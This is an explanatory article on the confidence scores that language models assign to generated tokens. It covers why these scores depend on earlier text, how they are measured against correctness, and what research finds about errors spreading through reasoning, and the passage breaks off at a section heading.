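# Why confidence scores for the words of a generated text are not independent, and what follows for their use

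## What a token confidence score is

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token it writes, and many systems report this number as a measure of the model's confidence. A token confidence score is any such number for a single generated token. Developers use these scores to colour doubtful words, grade whole answers, and decide when a person should check the output.

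A token confidence score is the model's confidence in a word, taking the preceding text as given. The scores are therefore not independent judgments of each word. If an early word is wrong, later words can score highly just because they fit the mistake. How much harm this does depends on how closely the scores are linked and how a system uses them.

### How a language model writes

A language model generates text in a loop. It takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus any text generated so far, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the prefix, and runs the model again. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) traces these probabilities to the network's last layer, the softmax, which turns raw numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1.

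The simplest way to pick a token is to always take the most probable one. Many systems instead draw at random, with a limit on how unlikely a token can be. One such limit, top-P, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-P at 0.5, only the first two can be drawn. So the chosen token is not always the most probable one, and a low score sometimes reflects only chance.

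### The numbers for one sentence

Suppose a user asks "What are whales?" and the model answers "Whales are big mammals." The probabilities below are invented, and each step has only a few candidates so the sums are easy to check. A real model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary.

| Token written | Candidates at that step | Log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales | Whales 0.80, They 0.15, Most 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.61 |
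| are | are 0.90, live 0.08, have 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.38 |
| big | large 0.45, big 0.40, huge 0.10, marine 0.05 | −0.92 | 1.11 |
| mammals | mammals 0.95, animals 0.04, fish 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| . (full stop) | full stop 0.70, that 0.20, and 0.10 | −0.36 | 0.80 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability of the token that the system wrote. Zero means certainty, and the further the value is below zero, the less likely the token was. Most systems return scores in this form, which is convenient because the probabilities of the tokens in a long text multiply to a tiny number, while their logarithms add. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model wrote "Art" with a log-probability of −0.028, a probability of 97.23%. "Sports" was the next most likely,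 at 1.39%.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are over all the candidates at a step, whichever one the system picks:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every candidate is equally likely. With four candidates the maximum is 1.39, so the 1.11 at "big" is not far from it. If the model had drawn "marine" instead, the log-probability would have dropped to −3.00, but the entropy would still be 1.11.

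Other scores also reduce the same distribution to one number. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four, including the log-probability of the top candidate and the difference between the log-probabilities of the top and twentieth candidates.

### Who uses the scores

The most visible uses of token confidence scores are in writing and coding tools. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's online playground included an option to highlight tokens with high or low probability. The notebook that accompanies UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Visualizing LLMs response uncertainty* (2024) shades each token red, with darker shades for higher probabilities. Autocomplete can use the same scores to offer a word only when its probability is high enough.

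Other systems act on the score without showing it to anyone. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for Google's developers, suggests accepting a classification only above a limit such as 90%, and sending a case to a human reviewer when the two leading labels have nearly equal log-probabilities. A content filter can work the same way, with labels such as "allowed" and "blocked". The software library in Arena AI's *Getting started* attaches log-probabilities to structured output, so a program that extracts names or amounts from documents can keep a score with each value. Zhou and colleagues also list research uses: choosing among candidate answers, rewarding a model during training, and deciding when to stop a line of reasoning.

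Access to token log-probabilities has narrowed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities and was told that this is intended for all 3.x models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page on using Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists the log-probability field as ignored. Some model hosts still supply log-probabilities. DeepInfra, for example, offers them for filtering and confidence scoring (*log probs*).

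### Three readings of one number

The 0.40 on "big" could be read as the probability of this wording, the probability that the statement is true, or the probability that a user will keep the word. Only the first reading is correct by construction.

In the whale sentence, "big" scored 0.40 because the model gave 0.45 to "large". The two words and "huge" are near-synonyms with a combined probability of 0.95, so the score for "big" does not reflect doubt about the size of whales. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.19, which is the probability of this exact string and would be a very poor estimate of the chance that whales are big mammals. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) discuss this effect as surface-form competition, in which several strings describe one event and divide its probability among them.

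Program code also leaves many choices open. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs can look different and do exactly the same thing. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that when a model names a new variable, any one name has a lower probability simply because many names would be reasonable.

High scores can be just as uninformative. Many words span several tokens, and the first token often makes the rest easy to predict. Zhou and colleagues found that later tokens of a word had higher average scores than the first in all five models they tested, on all four of their measures. Punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits also scored higher on average than word-like text. An answer full of formatting can therefore score higher than plain prose without being more accurate.

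Wagner and Abend use a biased coin, which lands heads more often than tails, to show how a model's probabilities can differ from the true ones. A model that imitates written text will reproduce how often people write "heads", which may differ from how often coins land that way. A model trained to give the best single prediction should put all its probability on heads, since that guess is right most often, even though the coin sometimes lands tails. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested similar cases, in which the prompt determines the right probabilities. Even the best models they tried did poorly, and the order and frequency of the words affected the results. When a statement has only one correct ending, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, the true distribution puts all its probability on that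 answer, so a low probability for it is more worrying.

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model reads an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and judges, true or false, whether the article has enough information to answer a question. For two questions that the article only partly covers, the model answered "False" with a confidence score of 99.14% and "True" with a score of 99.59%. OpenAI concludes that the score measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is correct.

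The model's probabilities do not measure whether a user will keep a word, so Vasconcelos and colleagues had to estimate this separately. They gave flawed code completions to nine programmers, six for each task, and asked them to make the code work. A token's edit probability was the share of programmers who changed it. In one of their examples, the model's probability was low at a function name, which did not necessarily contain an error, while the edit probability was high at a "1" that should have been "−1".

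### Measuring whether a score tracks correctness

Anyone who wants to use a score as evidence of truth has to test it on answers already marked right or wrong. Researchers use a few standard measures for this.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and how often the answers are correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) defines it as perfect when, among all answers with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct. For example, scores of 0.8 are calibrated if eight out of ten answers with that score are correct.

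Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) computes it in the usual way, by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If ten answers score 0.9 and seven are right, while ten others score 0.6 and six are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

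AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half, so random scores give 0.5 on average. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A well-calibrated system can still fail to rank answers. If it gives every answer 0.7 and is right seven times in ten, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5.

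An AUROC also depends on which answers are compared. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are correct, and all ten score one. Only one response to the hard question is correct, and all ten score zero. The AUROC is 0.9 when the twenty responses are pooled but 0.5 within either question, because the score separates easy questions from hard ones but not correct responses from incorrect ones. Amit and colleagues make the same distinction for long texts, between ranking pieces from many texts at once and ranking the pieces of a single text. The single-text figure is the relevant one for a tool that highlights doubtful words.

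The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) asks how well a score picks out the answers to discard. One removes answers step by step, least confident first, and plots the average quality of those that remain. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the formula, in which AUC is the area under that curve for the score, for random removal, and for an oracle that always removes the worst answers first:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

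The PRR is 0 for random removal and 1 for perfect removal. In the AUROC example, removing none, one, two and three of the four answers leaves accuracies of 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00. Perfect removal would give 0.50, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00, and random removal stays at 0.50 on average. If the area under each curve is the plain average of its four accuracies, the PRR is about 0.57. Papers differ in how far they run the curve. *ReDAct* (2026), on software agents that defer when uncertain, stops at 50% rejection, because rejecting nearly everything inflates the quality of what is left. In practice PRR and AUROC often agree, and Amit and colleagues found them almost perfectly correlated in their data.

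In selective generation, which PRR simulates, a system withholds or reroutes answers whose confidence is too low. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a toolkit for estimating the uncertainty of language models, compares its methods on this task. The results depend heavily on the limit chosen. With the same four answers, a limit of 0.5 lets three through, two of them right. A limit of 0.65 lets two through, one right and one wrong, which is no more accurate than using no filter.

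### What "independent" can mean

Two events are independent when the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. Each column below describes 100 hypothetical answers to the question of who wrote a certain symphony and when that composer was born. In both columns, 80 answers give the right composer and 70 give the right year.

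| Outcome | Independent errors | Linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Composer right, year right | 56 | 68 |
| Composer right, year wrong | 24 | 12 |
| Composer wrong, year right | 14 | 2 |
| Composer wrong, year wrong | 6 | 18 |

The product of 0.8 and 0.7 is 0.56, which matches the column of independent errors but is lower than the 0.68 in the column of linked errors. In the linked case, the year is right 85% of the time when the composer is right and 10% of the time when the composer is wrong, as expected if the model tends to give the birth year of whichever composer it has just named.

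Calling token scores independent can mean any of three things. One is that the tokens themselves are independent, so that writing "big" has no effect on what is likely to come next. This is false for any useful language model. In the whale example, "mammals" has a probability of 0.95 after "Whales are big" but was not among the candidates for the first word.

Another claim, the one at issue in the composer table, is that the errors are independent. Testing it requires marking the answer at each point as right or wrong, because the model's probabilities alone cannot show whether errors tend to occur together.

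The weakest claim is that the scores are uncorrelated along the text, meaning that a high score at one position does not tend to go with a high or a low score at the next. A test of this claim uses only the scores and doesn't require marking words as right or wrong, but it is easy to mistake for a test of whether the errors are linked. Suppose the score on the composer varies between 0.5 and 0.9, while the score on the year stays around 0.95 whoever the composer is. The two sets of scores could be uncorrelated while the errors are linked exactly as in the table. Scores can also be correlated in a text with no errors, because a text that moves between stock phrases and free description will have runs of high scores and runs of low ones.

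## Why each score depends on the words before it

### The chain rule

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For a prompt *x* and a text of *n* tokens,

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The rule is exact and doesn't assume independence. A language model computes these factors, since it takes in the whole prefix at every step. If the software samples from the model's probabilities without a limit such as top-P, the model would write the exact whale sentence in reply to that prompt with probability 0.19.

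Multiplying the scores does not assume that the words are independent, because each score is already conditional on the words before it. Under independence, the score for "mammals" would be its probability of being the fourth word regardless of the first three, and no model returns that number.

Each factor in the product is at best a conditional confidence, meaning confidence in a token assuming that the prefix is right, so it is a mistake to read it alone as the chance that the token is right. A reader deciding whether to believe a token needs the unconditional confidence, which is the chance that the token is right when the prefix may be wrong. The context matters in practice, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRU* when they scored the same answers with and without the preceding reasoning and got different confidence scores.

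### From conditional to unconditional confidence

A simplified model from Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, shows what the scores leave out. Every token in it is either right (T) or wrong (F), and its chance of being right depends only on whether the token just before it was right. Let *m*ᵢ be the unconditional chance that token *i* is right. A token can be right after a right token or right after a wrong one, and the law of total probability adds the two cases:

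$$m_i = p(T \mid T)\,m_{i-1} + p(T \mid F)\,(1 - m_{i-1})$$

For the linked errors in the composer table, the formula gives the year an overall chance of 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.70.

The model's score serves as an estimate of *p*(T given T), the probability that a token is correct given that the text before it is correct, because the model computes the score as if that text contained no mistakes. It gives no estimate of *p*(T given F), the probability that a token is correct when the earlier text is wrong. After a mistake, the score is still the probability of the next token as a continuation of the mistaken text. A token can therefore score highly because it follows naturally from the mistake, and be wrong for the same reason.

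Suppose a model reports scores of 0.40, 0.98 and 0.98 for three tokens, and the chance of being right after a mistake is 0.05. Then

$$m_1 = 0.40$$

$$m_2 = 0.98 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 \approx 0.42$$

$$m_3 = 0.98 \times 0.42 + 0.05 \times 0.58 \approx 0.44$$

The second and third tokens have confidence scores close to 1, yet each is more likely to be wrong than right. The chance of being right rises slightly with each of these tokens because the token before is more often wrong than right, which leaves more room for recovery than for new errors. At the second token, recovery adds 0.03 to that chance and new errors subtract 0.008.

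The chance that all three tokens are right is the product of the reported scores, 0.40 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.384. The mean of the scores is 0.79, which is far above both this product and the unconditional chance that any single token is right. Multiplying the three unconditional values gives 0.075, which is wrong because it counts the doubt about the first token three times.

The unknown term changes the answer for each token but not for the whole, as the same example shows with other values of *p*(T given F):

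| *p*(T given F) | Token 1 right | Token 2 right | Token 3 right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.384 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.384 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.384 |
| 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.384 |

The last column stays fixed because a text with no mistakes never enters the wrong state. In the bottom row, a mistake doesn't affect what follows, so the errors are independent. This is the only row where the reported scores equal the unconditional chances.

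This reasoning treats the reported scores as chances of correctness, which is an idealisation, as the 0.40 on "big" shows. Vazhentsev and colleagues say that real models do not satisfy the assumptions they make, since each token depends on many earlier ones in complicated ways. It can also be unclear whether a single token is right. If a model names the wrong composer and then gives that composer's true year of birth, the year is accurate for the composer named but is still the wrong answer to the question.

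### One doubtful word followed by confident ones

Vazhentsev and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. Asked which language has the most speakers in the world among those that are not official in the United States, the model wrongly answered "Spanish" and then repeated the question back as a statement. Only the first token of the answer had a low probability, and the 22 words after it were easy to predict because they copied the question.

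An uncertainty score based on the raw probabilities came to 0.06, close to full confidence. The researchers' trained method, which takes earlier doubt into account, gave 0.75. The model's scores were sound as predictions of wording, because the rest of the sentence is the likely continuation once it begins with "Spanish". But those 22 high scores give almost no evidence about the claim, and in an average they outweigh the one score that does.

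The same pattern appears in other text. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied model responses in which the tokens of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content presented as fact, had been marked. In several models, the first token of a hallucinated stretch had higher entropy than the ones after it and was far easier to detect.

### How an early error leads to others

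The words after "Spanish" merely fit the mistake. A mistake can also lead a model to make new false claims to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes/no questions to the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available at the time. The questions were about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

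GPT-4 and ChatGPT both gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time. The prime and flight questions take more steps than this type of network can do while computing one token, so the models often began with a wrong answer. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%. The models then generated a justification for the answer they had given. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as a factorisation, though that product is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. Across all three sets of questions, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false supporting claims as false in a new session, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

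Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models often had the relevant knowledge but made the false claims because these were consistent with their first word. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. But when GPT-4 still failed, a false early step usually led to more false steps.

A newer experiment supports the effect better than it supports this explanation. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 wrong answers from three models, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one, and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the truth of the replacement cannot explain the drop. When asked for the first fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111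 cases, so the first error on these obscure questions came from missing knowledge. The result also fits the formula poorly, because one mistake may do much more damage than another and the formula has only a single state called "wrong".

Experiments also contradict the assumption that only the previous token matters. Amit and colleagues altered parts of long answers in which the correct value of every part was known in advance, such as the entries of a matrix product. The accuracy of the later parts depended mainly on how much of the whole preceding answer was correct, and less on the nearby parts. Accuracy also fell as the preceding answer grew longer, but only up to a certain length.

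Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then one word per turn, and asked them to keep a running sum. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. As that share rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. Larger models were much more accurate than smaller ones after a long history free of errors, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

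A common estimate of reliability is that a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. Sinha and colleagues point out that this assumes constant, independent accuracy and no self-correction. The chain rule doesn't require these assumptions, because each step can have its own probability, conditional on the steps before it.

### How often a model recovers

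The worked example used an invented value of 0.05 for *p*(T given F). Experiments that plant an error in a model's reasoning give some idea of the real range. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) began with questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

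| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

These figures, read as estimates of *p*(T given F) for the final answer, range from about 0.35 to 0.97. Difficulty seems to explain most of the spread. When the researchers changed a number in the working, Gemma went wrong 3.9% of the time on school maths and 64.5% of the time on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Early errors also did more harm than late ones. Any method that uses one constant for the missing term will therefore be far off for some questions.

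The exact rates are uncertain. On a random sample of the hard reasoning questions, human annotators counted 24% of continuations as following the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Some of the planted errors also stated a wrong answer, so part of what looks like an error spreading through the reasoning may be copying. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how strongly models copy a stated answer. A small model was right 40% of the time when correct reasoning was followed by a wrong answer line, and 95% of the time when wrong reasoning was followed by a correct one.

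Planted errors also differ from those a model would make itself. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model's own failed attempts at 131 maths problems. It cuts each attempt at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, generates 32 continuations from each cut, and measures how accuracy falls as the wrong prefix grows.

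### Answers that follow long reasoning

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before a short answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 12", the token "12" in the answer line will have a probability near 1 whether or not 12 is correct. Any uncertainty about the total arose earlier, in the reasoning, so a system that scores only the answer misses it.

To get the model's confidence in the answer given only the prompt, one would have to marginalise over the reasoning, which means summing over everything the model could have written before the answer. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, write this sum, with *r* for a chain of reasoning, as

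$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{r} p(\text{answer} \mid r, \text{prompt})\; p(r \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a model has only two ways to reason about a problem. It takes the first with probability 0.6 and then answers 12 with probability 0.99. It takes the second with probability 0.4 and then answers 15 with probability 0.99 and 12 with probability 0.01. Either way, the usual answer has a score of 0.99, given the reasoning before it. Across both ways, the overall probability of 12 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, and that of 15 is about 0.40.

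Nobody can compute the sum for a real model. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different chains of 100 tokens, so Li and colleagues approximate the sum from a few tokens that the answer depends on most. Even the exact sum would only be the probability that the model arrives at 12, which can be high even if 12 is wrong, because a model can make the same mistake reliably.

When a model answers without reasoning first, its answer tokens can be quite informative about whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that answered multiple-choice questions directly. Scores based on the answer tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with between 0.51 and 0.68 for the confidence that the models stated in words or numbers.

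Reasoning can make this signal less reliable even as it improves the answers. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models that answer questions about images. On a set of visual maths problems, prompting one model to reason raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4% but lowered the PRR of the answer's probability from 0.43 to 0.22. A version of the same model trained to reason was right 80.3% of the time, but its PRR was 0.01, so discarding answers by their scores was hardly better than discarding them at random.

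Welch and colleagues attribute this to what they call implicit answer conditioning. The model reaches an answer in its reasoning before the answer line begins, and the token probabilities then measure agreement with that reasoning. In one of their examples, confidence in a length of 3 inches rises as the reasoning converges on it, though the true length is 2 inches. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning was not the cause.

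They also tested the explanation directly, on image questions that need outside knowledge. They kept each answer fixed, blanked out every mention of it in the reasoning, and recomputed the answer's probability. As a control, they blanked out the same number of random tokens.

| What stands before the answer | PRR of the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
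| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with random tokens blanked out | 0.210 |

This is good evidence that mentions of the answer cause much of the harm to the ranking on these questions. The evidence from the visual maths problems is less clear, because blanking out random tokens there also made the ranking much worse. For text, Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models and also found that reasoning raised accuracy but worsened the ranking of right and wrong parts.

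Some rise in confidence after reasoning is justified, because good reasoning is evidence for its conclusion. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model is likely to solve the problem, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether the answer it reached is correct. To be useful, the second estimate would have to fall when the reasoning is bad. The answer's token probability need not fall, because it is the probability of the answer given that reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

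Asking the model for its confidence does not always help either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence reported after solving a problem was often more reliable than confidence reported before. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems, it was less reliable, with the expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after and the AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695.

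### When the model corrects itself

Doubt about earlier words should not always lower confidence in later ones. A model may write a wrong number and then correct it, as in Jia and Mu's example, "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". In the formula, such a step has a high *p*(T given F). If the three tokens of the worked example are followed by a check that repairs 90% of mistakes and preserves 98% of correct work, the chance of being right rises from 0.44 to 0.98 × 0.44 + 0.90 × 0.56, or about 0.94.

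The product of the conditional scores cannot show this recovery because it gives the chance that every step was right. Adding the check lowers that chance from 0.384 to 0.376. This is the relevant number for someone who needs every statement in the text to be true, but it is far too low as an estimate of the chance that the final answer is right.

Reasoning models do recover from bad prefixes, although it is harder to say how. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell whether models openly corrected the error or silently ignored it, because the proportions changed greatly with the instructions given to the labelling model. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models sometimes gave the right final answer from corrupted reasoning alone, with the question removed, which suggests that they were not simply starting again. By contrast, the reasoning models that Sinha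 and colleagues tested on running sums were as accurate after a history full of errors as after a clean one, and their reasoning did not refer to the earlier totals.

It is also unclear how fast doubt should fall after an error. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tracks one score for the current step and another for whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. In its examples, the second score rose quickly after an error and fell only after sustained correction.

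An agent takes many actions in pursuit of a goal, so its early doubt may concern an approach that it later abandons. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated at the last step with their average over the first 70% of the task. Confidence at the last step was 15 points higher than that average when the agent succeeded and 6 points lower when it failed. Confidence in successful and failed tasks diverged only near the end.

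## How strongly the scores move together

Each score depends on the words before it, but the scores in a real text could still rise and fall together strongly or only weakly. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The size of the correlation matters because a thousand scores that largely repeat one another provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

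### From one reasoning step to the next

In *LoRU*, Zhang and colleagues had an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, answer difficult factual questions in explicit steps, without a search engine. They took 839 pairs of neighbouring steps from 100 responses and measured each step's uncertainty as the average negative log-probability of its tokens. They scored every step twice, once with the question and the earlier steps as context and once alone.

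When both steps were scored in context, the correlation between a step's uncertainty and the previous step's was 0.456. In a straight-line fit, one step's uncertainty would account for about a fifth of the variation in the next. When the previous step was scored alone and the next step was still scored in context, the correlation was 0.048, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

As the researchers acknowledge, these figures do not show that doubt in one step causes doubt in the next. Some questions may be hard from start to finish, which would raise the uncertainty of every step. The data partly support this explanation, because the correlation between neighbouring steps fell to 0.171 after the researchers subtracted each response's average uncertainty.

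The contrast between 0.456 and 0.048 doesn't prove that context creates the correlation either. When the researchers scored each step alone, the scores of neighbouring steps correlated at 0.656, which must come from similarities in the steps' text, such as vocabulary or format. But the correlation in context was still 0.459 after they controlled for these isolated scores and for the steps' position and length, so similar text doesn't fully explain it.

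The correlation also falls with distance:

| Steps apart | Correlation in context | After subtracting each response's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.456 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.349 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.346 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.283 | −0.002 |

At three or more steps apart, the values in the last column are indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction lowers correlations somewhat in short responses, so the true values may be higher. Even so, most of the correlation between distant steps seems to arise because confidence is low throughout some responses and high throughout others.

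Single tokens follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured token entropy in two smaller models on contest mathematics and two sets of factual questions. After they removed each response's average level and the general drift from start to end, the correlation between tokens' entropies faded within a few tokens. They therefore developed a method that ranks each token's uncertainty against that of the previous 20 tokens.

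### The same answer after different text

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on two-part questions in which the second part depends on the answer to the first. They supplied a first answer that was right, wrong but similar to the right one, or clearly wrong, and had Llama-3.1-8B answer the second part. They scored this second answer twice, once after the whole chain and once after a direct question that already contained the first answer. For example, if the chain named Haydn as the composer, the direct question might be "Where was Haydn born?"

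Across 1,042 such chains, the same answer scored higher after the chain in 63.7% of cases. The average gain in log-probability was 0.30 per token, equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by 1.35. The gain was about as large when the first answer was clearly wrong as when it was right, so it does not indicate sound reasoning.

The gain also had almost no correlation (0.023) with the model's uncertainty about the first answer. The experiment therefore shows that preceding text changes confidence, as one would expect of a conditional score, but it does not show that doubt about one answer carries over to the next.

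Changing the prompt can have a much larger effect. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of short factual questions. They kept each model's answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed, changed the text before the answer, and recomputed the answer's token score, which was the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

| Text before the answer | Average score | AUROC |
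|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Each model produced its answer from a prompt for a best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The AUROC was higher with this prompt in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Raising every score by the same factor would leave the AUROC unchanged, so the prompt also changed how the answers ranked by score.

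The average ECE changed only from 0.309 to 0.308, but the errors were mostly in opposite directions. The average score was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, but above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

Most of the change came from the instruction. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.549, while adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised it to about 0.72. This may be partly because a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, so a bare name is an unlikely opening even if the model knows the answer.

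A cutoff of 0.5 would reject the typical answer after the bare question but accept it after the original prompt. Kim and Kang therefore advise setting any cutoff under the prompt that the system will use. They tested only short answers without prior reasoning, so the effect may differ in long texts.

### Scores that follow the kind of text

Some of the correlation between scores does not come from doubt about facts. Zhou and colleagues scored 660,480 responses from five models to competition mathematics and science questions. The table gives their average entropies, computed from the 20 most probable tokens at each position.

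| Type of token | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Word-like text | 0.54 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 0.24 |
| Mathematical symbols | 0.16 |
| Tokens containing digits | 0.05 |
| First part of a two-part word | 0.45 |
| Second part of a two-part word | 0.05 |

Passages of arithmetic among prose make neighbouring scores more alike. Split words make them less alike, because a low score for the first part of a word is followed by a high score for the second. The correlation measured in a text therefore depends partly on its mix of words and numbers and on how the model splits words. Merging the parts of each word into one score removes the effect of splitting.

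The difficulty of the question is another shared influence on the scores. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of questions that a model answered correctly at different rates. When the score was the gap in log-probability between the top and twentieth candidates, the easier question had the higher average score with probability 0.740. When they compared a right and a wrong response to the same question, the right one scored higher with probability 0.615. With entropy as the score, this second probability was 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

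Part of the difference arises because the two comparisons include different questions. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong can count only in the comparison between questions. When the researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, the between-question figure fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its difference from the within-question figure of 0.615 was no longer statistically clear.

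The AUROC across all responses was high (0.799) because in about 99% of the pairs of one right and one wrong response, the two responses answered different questions. When both answered the same question, the right response scored higher only 58% of the time.

The early scores contain much of the information about a question's difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores over more tokens from the start of a response, the averages ranked questions by difficulty better, but the improvement largely levelled off at around 1,000 tokens. Information about the correctness of a particular response was concentrated near the end.

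They used both findings to save computation. Their system generated fewer responses when the opening scores were high, and gave more weight in the final vote to responses with high closing scores. It generated 82.4% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 256 responses, and accuracy rose from 78.71% to 79.54%.

### How much evidence correlated scores contain

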